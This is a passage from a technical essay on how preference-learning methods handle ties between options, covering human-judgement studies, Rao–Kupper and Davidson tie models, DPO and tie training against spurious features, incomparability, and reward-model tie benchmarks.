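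So whether two options tie depends on whether one sums reward or regret. The tie-breaker definition, read in terms of $Q^*$, matches regret, because an action is in $A^*(s)$ exactly when its regret is 0. Comparing short clips by collected reward produces many more ties. From the centre tile, a single move in any direction earns −1, so all four moves tie, including the two that are suboptimal under the definition.

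Comparisons based on collected reward can even fail to show what the task is. Suppose the designer adds 2 to every reward on the floor. Every two-move clip gains 4, so comparisons between these clips stay the same. But each ordinary move now earns +1, and the robot does best by never reaching the goal. In the delivery study, a reward learned with the collected-reward model from the first batch of answers always led to worse driving than random moves. The researchers then added pairs in which one clip ends earlier, so the answers could show whether an extra move is good or bad. With enough of the combined data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, though the regret model needed fewer answers.

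### What people answer when a model predicts a tie

The regret model also predicted people's answers better than the collected-reward model. On a loss where pure guessing gives 0.69 and lower is better, collected reward had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57. Neither is impressive, since the models gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 54% and 56%, respectively. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pairs, because the researchers picked many pairs on which the two models disagree.

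A more flexible model that weights the three parts of regret separately had a loss of 0.55. In the best fit, the value at the end of a clip counted almost as much as the reward collected, but the value at the start counted only about half as much. People seem to have given the van some credit for being in a good position even when it started in one. With these weights, Approach scores 2.8, Retreat −0.2 and Arrival 4.2, so no two tie.

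This leaves open whether people answer "same" when the options really are tied. Neither model assigns that answer any probability. Each gives left and right equal probability when the options are tied, and the researchers score "same" as half a choice for each side. Even a model that predicts an exact tie then has a loss of 0.69 when a person answers "same", which is the same as random guessing. A good fit therefore doesn't show that people recognise ties.

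The plot of the answers has a similar limitation. It shows the proportion of people who favoured each clip, and a proportion of one half could mean that everyone saw a tie or that people disagreed. The main statistical test excludes exact ties in collected reward and uses pairs where the clips differ by \$1 or \$2. In those pairs, people still respond to how much the van's position improves. The data are public, so someone could count the "same" answers at the points where each model predicts a tie. If people often chose a side there, and the same person kept choosing the same kind of clip, that would suggest preference in the narrow sense.

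### Changing the answers by changing the question

Researchers can also influence which measure people use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to judge clips the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for methods like that of Christiano and colleagues.) The researchers used the delivery van again and assigned people to groups at random.

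In one experiment, the screen showed the collected reward or the regret of each clip. In another, people learned to work out one of these quantities and practised with feedback before they judged the clips. A variation of this experiment trained people on the van but then had them judge clips of a spaceship with different rewards. The last of these experiments changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

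The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each measure, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers steered towards that measure.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Agreement with collected reward | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training on the same task | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
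| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In all four control groups, the answers agreed with regret more often than with collected reward, which supports the earlier result. But training shifted people's answers strongly towards collected reward, and the question about immediate outcomes shifted them somewhat. The question about decision-making made almost no difference, perhaps because people already judged the clips that way.

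The larger effects are convincing, but the effect of wording is less so. Each group had only nine people, who judged up to 50 pairs each, and the significance tests compare pairs rather than people, so one or two unusual participants could strongly affect the result. The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 people in that experiment for failing comprehension and attention checks.

People did not necessarily agree with the rule they followed. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), those who trained on regret rated their agreement with it at an average of 6.3, against 4.2 for those who trained on collected reward. Training on collected reward included an instruction not to pick a path because the van looked likely to do better later. Someone following this instruction may answer "same" for Approach and Retreat while thinking that Retreat is silly.

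This is a problem for the idea of a perceived tie. Suppose a woman compares Approach and Retreat. If the question is about immediate outcomes, she may say they are the same, since she loses 2 either way. If it is about decision-making, she picks Approach. An observer who builds her human reward, $R_H$, from her answers would conclude from the first that walking away from the goal is as good to her as walking towards it, and from the second that it is worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. If so, an answer of "same" depends on the question as well as the person, and we need to know which question she was answering before we call it a tie.

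### When luck enters the clip

Chance makes it harder to tell which clips tie. A certain reward of 2 has the same expected reward as a coin toss for 4 or 0, but someone who watches a clip also sees how the coin landed. If clips are compared by the reward collected, a winning toss beats the certain 2 and a losing toss does worse. If they are compared by regret, all the clips tie, because neither decision was a mistake.

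Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add another measure for such cases, the change in expected return. It is the reward collected plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting position. A winning toss scores +2, a losing toss −2 and the certain reward 0. When chance plays no part, this measure ranks clips exactly as regret does.

To test it, they added tunnels to the van's map. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, which is worth the risk far from the destination but not close to it. Ten people per group judged the clips. The researchers hoped that the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would direct attention to where the van ended up. Agreement with the change in expected return rose only from 68% to 69%, but the answers fitted the regret model significantly better than the control group's did. With the question about decision-making,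 which should have favoured regret, agreement with the regret model fell from 66% to 61%, but not significantly.

A robot that learns a user's tastes from clips could therefore wrongly conclude that she likes to gamble, if she judges by results and happens to see more winning coin tosses than losing ones. To learn which of two options she prefers when both have the same expected reward, the robot would have to show her the options before the coin lands.

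### Demonstrations that people would not choose

Unlike a comparison, which presents a person with both options, a demonstration shows the observer only the option she took. Tripathi learns the human reward from demonstrations, assuming that they express what the person prefers. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* points out that this assumption is too strong even for a perfect demonstrator. If several actions are optimal, demonstrating one does not show that the person prefers it to the others.

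People may also demonstrate something they like less. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera had 20 people explore how they wanted a robot arm to move in several household tasks. A participant first demonstrated a task, such as putting a dish into a dishwasher. The robot then adjusted its own motion over a series of interactions until it had estimated how she wanted the motion to look. For the next task, such as closing the dishwasher, it tried to reuse what it had learned.

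The reuse did not work well because people wanted different motions for different tasks, especially in smoothness. Preferences also differed from person to person. According to ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, the publisher's announcement of the study, "users do not perform demonstrations according to their preferences". They wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves.

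If the task reward counts only whether the dish reaches the rack, a jerky motion and a smooth one tie, so wanting the smooth one is a preference under the tie-breaker definition. Yet an observer using Tripathi's method would infer from the jerky demonstration that the person prefers jerky motion. Tripathi's assumption that people know the environment completely does not prevent this error, because a person can know how they want the dish to travel and still be unable to move it that way.

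The study is small and covers only short tasks with one kind of robot. Its options were also not exact ties, because the interface drew them from a Pareto front, a set in which any option that is better on one measure is worse on another. A smoother motion might, for example, follow the demonstrated path less closely, so people were choosing how to trade such measures against each other. Still, the same people demonstrated the tasks and chose among the options, and their choices did not match their demonstrations. That is hard to reconcile with treating a demonstration as a statement of preference.

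### Making pizza with a robot

Other demonstrations are less awkward because the person is doing her share of the work. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people who made pizzas with a robot. The robot fetched the ingredients and the person put them on the pizza. She could press a button to approve or disapprove of the robot's actions, but she was busy cooking, so the robot also learned from what she did.

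The setup is close to the tie-breaker definition. Both partners share a reward, which is the goal reward plus a weighted preference reward. The robot knows the goal reward and has to learn the preference reward. Candon and colleagues assume that the two do not conflict, that ignoring the goal is worse than ignoring a preference, and that only the goal is public.

If "do not conflict" means that some action is always best for both the task and the preference, then the weight cannot change which action is best. It changes only how consistently the model predicts the person will take that action. Adding the rewards then gives the same choices as putting the task first and using preference to break ties. The no-conflict assumption ensures this result, which elsewhere comes from a small weight or a lexicographic order. The assumption fails when someone wants an ingredient that takes longer to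 fetch and the goal reward counts time.

Each time the person acts, the robot records her action as accepted and every other action she could have taken as rejected. It labels its own actions the same way when she approves of them, and reverses the labels when she disapproves. It then looks for the preference that makes these records most probable, assuming that she usually, but not always, takes the action with the most reward. In simulations, combining her actions with her button presses improved the robot's estimates of her preferences. With real users, Candon and colleagues saw a similar trend, though a trend is weaker evidence.

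When two options are tied, "rejected" is too strong a word for the one not chosen. If a cook does not care whether mushrooms or peppers go on first but always reaches for the nearest bowl, and that bowl holds mushrooms, the robot may learn a preference for mushrooms. This is the same mistake as reading a preference into the shopper's choice of the left-hand can.

The method also assumes that a person has the same preference for her own work and the robot's, so a cook who puts the cheese on early also wants the robot to bring it early. This seems plausible for the order of ingredients, because she can choose it as easily for herself as for the robot. The assumption would have failed in the dishwasher study, where people wanted the robot to move differently from themselves. Whether a person's own behaviour reveals what she wants from a robot probably depends on how freely she could have behaved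 otherwise.

### A test with flat-pack furniture

Assembly work would suit the tie-breaker definition better than any of these tasks. A bookcase with four shelves comes out the same whichever order the shelves go in, and there are $4! = 24$ possible orders. An experimenter could make them tie by paying a fixed sum for a finished bookcase, much as the delivery study fixed its reward in dollars. The payment would not depend on how long the assembly took.

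People who pick at random would repeat their first order in the next session about one time in 24, and in both of the next two sessions one time in 576. If many people kept to their own orders, and those orders differed, that would be the pattern the definition predicts. This alone would not prove preference, since most people also had a favourite between two equally rewarded targets. As with the soup cans, the experimenter would have to move the parts around between sessions, and then pay a cent less for a builder's usual order. If a builder kept to that order, and said that she noticed the missing cent and that her way was worth it, she would be a counterexample to the claim that preferences only break ties.

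She should also watch a robot build the bookcase in several orders and say which she likes best. She may not pick the order she uses herself. She might start at the bottom only because she can't hold the top shelf in place while she reaches for the screws, which the robot can do.

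## Tied comparisons in training reward models and language models

People who compare answers from language models often like two equally, but whether they can say so depends on the rating scale. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has "about the same" in the middle with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. The eight-point scale has no middle option, so a person who sees no difference still has to favor one answer.

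Developers also discard close comparisons they have paid to collect. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses before this stage of training.

### What a forced choice does to the scores

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, describe a typical pair of nearly tied answers from a public dataset. A user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running she is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program she is looking for. The average difference in reward between the two answers was 0.0027 across ten reward models trained on the dataset, but a labeller had to choose one as better.

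If people pick at random when they see a tie, forcing them to choose doesn't distort the estimate for two equally good answers. Each wins half the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward difference of 0. But forced choice makes small differences look smaller than they are. Suppose the true difference is 1 and that, with a tie option, people would choose the better answer 47.5% of the time, the worse one 10.9% of the time and a tie otherwise. Without that option, the ties split evenly and the better answer wins 68.3% of the time, which the formula converts to a difference of 0.77.

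Liu and colleagues give the general relation. If $d$ is the true difference and $\theta \ge 1$ measures how readily people declare ties, the learned difference is

$$\hat d = d + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

The second term always moves the estimate towards zero, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. In the example, $\theta = 3$, so the error never exceeds 0.51. Very small differences shrink by a quarter, while a difference of 5 shrinks only to 4.5.

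Better answers still get higher scores, so the error matters mainly when a system weighs one score difference against another. The forced choices may also not fit any single set of scores. If three answers are spaced 1 apart, the formula puts neighbours 0.77 apart and the outer two 1.61 apart, but in a single set of scores the outer two would be 1.54 apart, twice the gap between neighbours.

All of this assumes that labellers pick at random among ties, but in the experiment with 32 participants, most had a favourite between equally rewarded targets. If labellers tend to choose the longer of two answers they consider equally good, a reward model will learn to reward length.

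### Two formulas with room for a tie

Two old extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties their own probability. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of the two answers. In the model of Rao and Kupper, from 1967,

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \theta e^{r_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}{(e^{r_1}+\theta e^{r_2})(e^{r_2}+\theta e^{r_1})}.$$

In Davidson's model, from 1970,

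$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+2\nu e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+2\nu e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}}.$$

Chen and colleagues set $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, which makes equally good answers tie half the time. With those settings and a true difference of 1, the models predict:

| | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
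| Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | – | 26.9% |
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two options is below a threshold, here $\log\theta$. This is Luce's sugar-in-coffee threshold with noise added. Davidson wanted to keep the Bradley–Terry odds of one option beating the other, so he made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

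In both models, people often declare a tie when one answer is clearly better, so a recorded tie means only that the person perceived the answers as equal. The formulas could also model the "same" answers in the delivery-van study.

### Training on ties instead of discarding them

Liu and colleagues wanted to fit the Rao–Kupper model to human comparisons with ties but found such data scarce and expensive to collect, so they had language models label the ties. Training with the Rao–Kupper model consistently beat training with Bradley–Terry. For datasets with no tie labels, they also offer a correction that removes the distortion from the training loss, but it only works if people pick at random between tied options.

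Chen and colleagues worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the language model itself as a reward function. If the trained model gives an answer the probability $\pi$ and the model before training gave it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the answer's implicit reward is

$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

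where $\beta$ sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point. DPO then fits these rewards to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

In translation tests, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse, and the same happened in a summarisation test. Adding ties did not cause this decline when the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula replaced Bradley–Terry. In all versions, ties kept the trained model closer to its starting point.

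That last effect follows from the definition of the reward. Two tied answers should have equal rewards, and they do if training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the original model wrote one answer three times as often as the other, a model that has learned the tie perfectly still does. As with the learning methods for exact ties, the initial policy determines which answer is favored unless something else breaks the tie.

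Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, used ties to train simulated robots. A simulated teacher labeled two clips equal when their true rewards differed by less than a threshold. For these pairs, the researchers added the squared difference between the two learned rewards to the usual training loss. Across four existing methods and eight tasks, this raised the average score by 27%.

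They report the other two tasks separately because the percentages are so large. In the more extreme one, where the agent has to move a ball to a target, the average gain was 40,490%. The four methods scored between 0.8 and 1.6 without the penalty and between 165 and 718 with it. Fewer than 5% of the comparisons in this task had a clear winner, since most early attempts fail equally. A reward model that ignores the ties may give two equal failures quite different scores, and the agent is then trained to favor one over the other.

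Like the poster's $R_H$, the penalty treats equality as transitive. A chain of near ties therefore moves the rewards of all its options closer together, and comparisons with a clear winner have to separate them.

### Features that happen to go with good answers

By 2026, researchers had found another use for ties. People's comparisons contain accidental patterns, such as better answers tending to be longer or more flattering. A model that learns to favour length will do well until it meets cases where longer answers aren't better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) calls features like length and flattery spurious, and those that determine an answer's true value causal.

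They analyse a simple model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Let $\mu$ be the average difference in each feature between the winner and the loser of a comparison, and let $\Sigma$ contain the average products of those differences. If differences in score are small, the change in weights that DPO settles on, $\tilde\theta$, satisfies

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

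Their first theorem states that spurious features generically get nonzero weight if winners have more of them on average, or if they correlate with causal features. More data of the same kind does not help, because the equation contains only averages.

Suppose the model recommends hotels, and two hotels always differ by one unit in quality and one unit in lobby size. The better hotel has the bigger lobby in 90% of pairs. People pick the better hotel 60% of the time and the hotel with the bigger lobby 60% of the time. Then both entries of $\mu$ are $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and with $\beta = 1$ the equation becomes

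$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\tilde\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution gives quality and lobby size a weight of 0.22 each, so the model cares as much about lobbies as about quality.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If people pick the hotel with the bigger lobby 58% of the time instead of 60%, the weights become 0.4 for quality and exactly 0 for the lobby. And 58% is what we should expect if lobbies have no influence, since $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. The extra two points might come from people being slightly impressed by lobbies, or from hotels with big lobbies also having better views, which the quality score leaves out.

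*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) summarises the theory as showing that these methods make a model give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and no misspecified comparisons. The 58% case is a counterexample, and not an isolated one, because the spurious weight is zero whenever people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and true value is a weighted sum of the causal features. The theorem allows for such exceptions with the word "generically". In practice, however, training usually stops before the weights settle, and the first updates raise the weight of every feature that winning options have more of. In the 58% case, they raise the lobby's weight 80% as fast as quality's.

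### Tie training

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equal value that differ in spurious features, choosing the "winner" of each pair by tossing a coin, and leaving the rest of the training unchanged.

Random labels can teach the model to score equally good options equally. Suppose it scores the big-lobby hotel 1 higher than an equally good hotel with a small lobby. Its loss on this pair is 0.31 if the random label favours the big lobby and 1.31 if it favours the small one, so 0.81 on average. A model that scores the two hotels equally has a loss of 0.69 either way. Scoring one hotel higher raises the loss more when the label disagrees than it lowers it when the label agrees, so training pushes the difference in scores towards zero. Because the hotels do not differ in quality, these pairs do not change the weight the model gives to quality.

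In the hotel example, if ties make up 30% of the training pairs, the lobby's weight falls from 0.22 to 0.10 and quality's weight rises to 0.32. If ties make up half, the weights are 0.06 and 0.35. If every pair were a tie, the lobby's weight would be 0, but the model would also have no evidence that quality is good.

For DPO, these weights are changes from the starting model. Tie training therefore removes what the model would have learned about lobbies from the comparisons, but not what it had already learned. A language model that already favoured long answers would still favour them. A separate reward model trained from scratch does not have this problem.

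Moya and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, where the results matched the theory, and then on a small neural network. For the network, they reversed the correlations after training, so that relying on spurious features led to the wrong choice. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With a quarter of the pairs tied, accuracy rose to about 70%.

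They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model that is tiny by 2026 standards, to choose between invented hotels. Features such as price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value, while others, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, only correlated with it. The correlation in training was almost perfect. The table gives accuracy when the correlation stayed the same, disappeared or reversed.

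| Training data | Same | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models that trained on ties saw more data, but this is unlikely to explain the gain, since the two kinds of tie came in equal numbers and had different effects. (The paper gives a mixing fraction of 0.3, which by its own definition means 70% ties, but 30% seems to be the intended figure.) The tied options were only approximately equal in value, which is encouraging because exact ties would be hard to find in real data. The hotel experiment is still a very favourable test, because the researchers knew which features were spurious and built the ties accordingly.

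In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ties are worth training on. They show that training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores its two options equally. They therefore train a model on clear preferences first, then pick the ties whose two options it scores most differently. On a similar hotel test with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. The gain was smaller, from 59.3% to 68.4%, in a second test, where safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer afterwards.

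Selection makes wrongly labelled ties in the pool more harmful. If someone has labelled a good answer and a bad one as equal, a reasonably accurate model will score them very differently, so the method will pick that pair early and train the model to ignore a real difference. In these experiments, the researchers largely prevented such mistakes by building the ties through changes to only irrelevant details of one option. *Selective Tie Learning* does not show how to build reliable ties from ordinary data.

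### Who decides that two answers are equal?

A sceptic could say that training on ties assumes we can already tell which answers are equally good. If we could, we would hardly need to worry that a model confuses looking good with being good. If a hurried judge declares a tie because two answers look equally good, the pair may teach the model to ignore a difference in actual quality.

This objection is right about hurried judges, but the method can still be useful. Suppose an expert spends an hour on each pair and ordinary labellers spend a minute. Options that the expert judges to be tied will often look different at first glance, so training on these pairs makes the model rely less on first impressions. This training cannot make the model better than the expert, and it leaves any errors she shares with the labellers.

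An annotator with an hour to spare could work out which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better, but there is still reason to use a coin toss instead. The closer the answers are, the less the model can learn about quality from her verdict, and the more easily length or tone can sway her. Even a small bias in her verdicts would restore the correlation that the ties are meant to remove, and a coin toss avoids that bias.

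Instead of using ties, developers could collect pairs in which the better answer is also the shorter one. Each such pair reduces a preference for length more than a tie does. But developers must identify the feature in advance, and too many of these pairs would train the model to prefer short answers. Ties stop having an effect once the model has no preference between the two answers, and they work on any feature that differs between them, including ones that nobody has thought of.

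That breadth is a drawback for personalisation. If the commuter's two coffee shops appeared as a tie with random labels, training would push the robot to be indifferent to noise levels, when she wants it to favour the quiet shop. Tie training treats every feature outside the task as spurious, but under the tie-breaker definition her preferences are about those features.

The two aims are compatible if they apply to different rewards. Developers could use ties to keep accidental likings out of the shared task reward $R$, and then learn each user's preference reward $P$ from her own choices. They would need to record who made each choice. If half the users always pick the quiet shop and half always pick the loud one, the pooled data look like a tie with random labels, although nobody is indifferent.

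### Letting people say that they cannot compare

A tie is also the wrong label for the coffee and the jasmine tea, where neither was better and a small improvement to one did not make it better than the other. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that one behaviour is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable. The researchers take "incomparable" to mean that the behaviours conflict, as when one way of driving is faster and the other is safer.

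Each behaviour then has several rewards instead of one. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the differences between two options on two criteria. The model gives each answer a score:

- The first option is better: $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$.
- The second option is better: $-(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$.
- They are equal: a constant $a$.
- They are incomparable: $g\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2|/\sqrt{2} + b$, where $g$ measures sensitivity to conflict and $b$ is another constant.

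The probability of an answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. In the earlier example, the coffee has 3 for sharpness and 0 for fragrance, and the tea has 0 and 3, so the differences are 3 and −3. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $g = 0.5$, the model predicts that the woman calls the drinks incomparable 64% of the time. If the tea's fragrance improves to 4, this probability rises to 70%. In line with Chang's argument, the improvement does not make the tea better than the coffee.

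Training on a tie therefore moves the two options' scores closer together on both criteria, while training on an incomparable pair moves them apart in opposite directions on the two criteria. The label for an incomparable pair does not specify which option is ahead on which criterion, so score differences of 3 and −3 fit it exactly as well as −3 and 3. Differences of zero, halfway between these, fit it badly. The training loss therefore has two minima with a region of higher loss between them. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more criteria, no model that treats the four answers sensibly can have a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum.

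Ordinary training can therefore get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. Drago and colleagues prove a guarantee for such cases, but it contains an error term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. They also give a procedure that finds the best solution for two criteria, though it does not identify which recovered reward is sharpness and which is fragrance. With three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the answers equally well, but the sum of the criteria can always be recovered.

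These results are mathematical, apart from an illustration on a grid. In real data, people may also say they cannot compare two options because the clip is blurry or the question is vague. The delivery-van study had a "can't tell" button, and people probably sometimes pressed it because they were confused rather than conflicted.

### Correct first, then good

A program can check a language model's answers to some requests. If the task reward is 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for an incorrect one, all correct solutions tie, just as all successful ways of putting the mug on the table do. A developer who ranks solutions first by correctness and then by qualities such as clarity and tone is using preference to break these ties, so a wrong solution never ranks above a correct one.

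Lambert describes how developers can build comparisons automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or an answer that follows a checkable instruction with one that ignores it. He reports that in such narrow domains these pairs can work better than judgements of quality. However, the model learns nothing from them about which of two correct answers to give.

HERO, a 2025 method for training models on mathematical reasoning, uses a checker to sort a model's answers into correct and incorrect, then a reward model to score the answers within each group. It rescales these scores into a separate range for each group, so no incorrect answer can score higher than a correct one. Ranking the incorrect answers helps on hard problems, where every attempt may fail and the checker alone would give them all the same score. In its developers' tests, HERO did better than training on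 the checker alone or the reward model alone.

Separate bands do not guarantee that correctness comes first, because training maximises average reward. Suppose correct answers score between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on quality, and wrong answers score about 0. A model that is always right but writes as badly as possible averages 0.9. A model that writes as well as possible but is right 85% of the time averages $0.85 \times 1.1 = 0.935$, so training would favour it. With a band from 0.99 to 1.01, better style could make up for at most a 2% drop in correctness, but narrowing the band this much brings back the small-weight problem.

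The order also depends on the checker. If the checker rejects a correct answer because of unusual formatting, that answer stays in the lower band regardless of its quality.

### Testing whether a reward model sees a tie

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes a part called "Ties". One of its questions asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap in score between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

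Suppose a reward model gives the seven colours of the rainbow scores from 4 to 6 and gives "pink" 3.5. It ranks every correct answer above the wrong one. But the lowest-scoring correct answer beats "pink" by only 0.5, while the correct answers differ from each other by up to 2, so the choice of correct colour can change the score more than whether the colour is in the rainbow.

The comparison is relative because learned scores almost never tie exactly. A reward model can therefore pass with differences that still matter in training. In the standard method, a difference in reward of $\Delta$ multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two answers by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring "red" 0.5 above "violet" multiplies the ratio of "red" to "violet" by about 148. If every wrong answer scores far lower, the reward model passes the test, but the language model trained on it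 still outputs "red" almost every time.

The test also assumes that nobody has a favourite. A reward model trained for a user who loves violet should score "violet" well above "red", and might therefore do worse on the test. The test score is thus informative about a shared task reward but not a personal one.

### Poems, oceans and explanations

Lambert sees less overlap between correctness and preference. He says developers turn to preferences when there is "no right answer", and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. This fits the tie-breaker definition as an extreme case. If the task reward doesn't rank the poems, they all tie and the choice depends entirely on preference.

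Most requests, however, have some parts that an answer can get wrong and others that are a matter of taste. One of Lambert's examples asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters. A program can check for capitals, but it cannot rank two descriptions that are both in lowercase. Even the goldfish request asked for a short poem, so a very long one would fail it however good it was.

For such requests, someone has to decide what the task reward includes before two responses can count as tied. Lambert lists "Which explanation is clearer?" among the questions with no right answer. That seems fair when a reader understands both explanations and likes one better. But if a student asks for help and cannot follow the explanation she gets, it has failed at its task, and her preference for a clearer one is not a choice between tied options.
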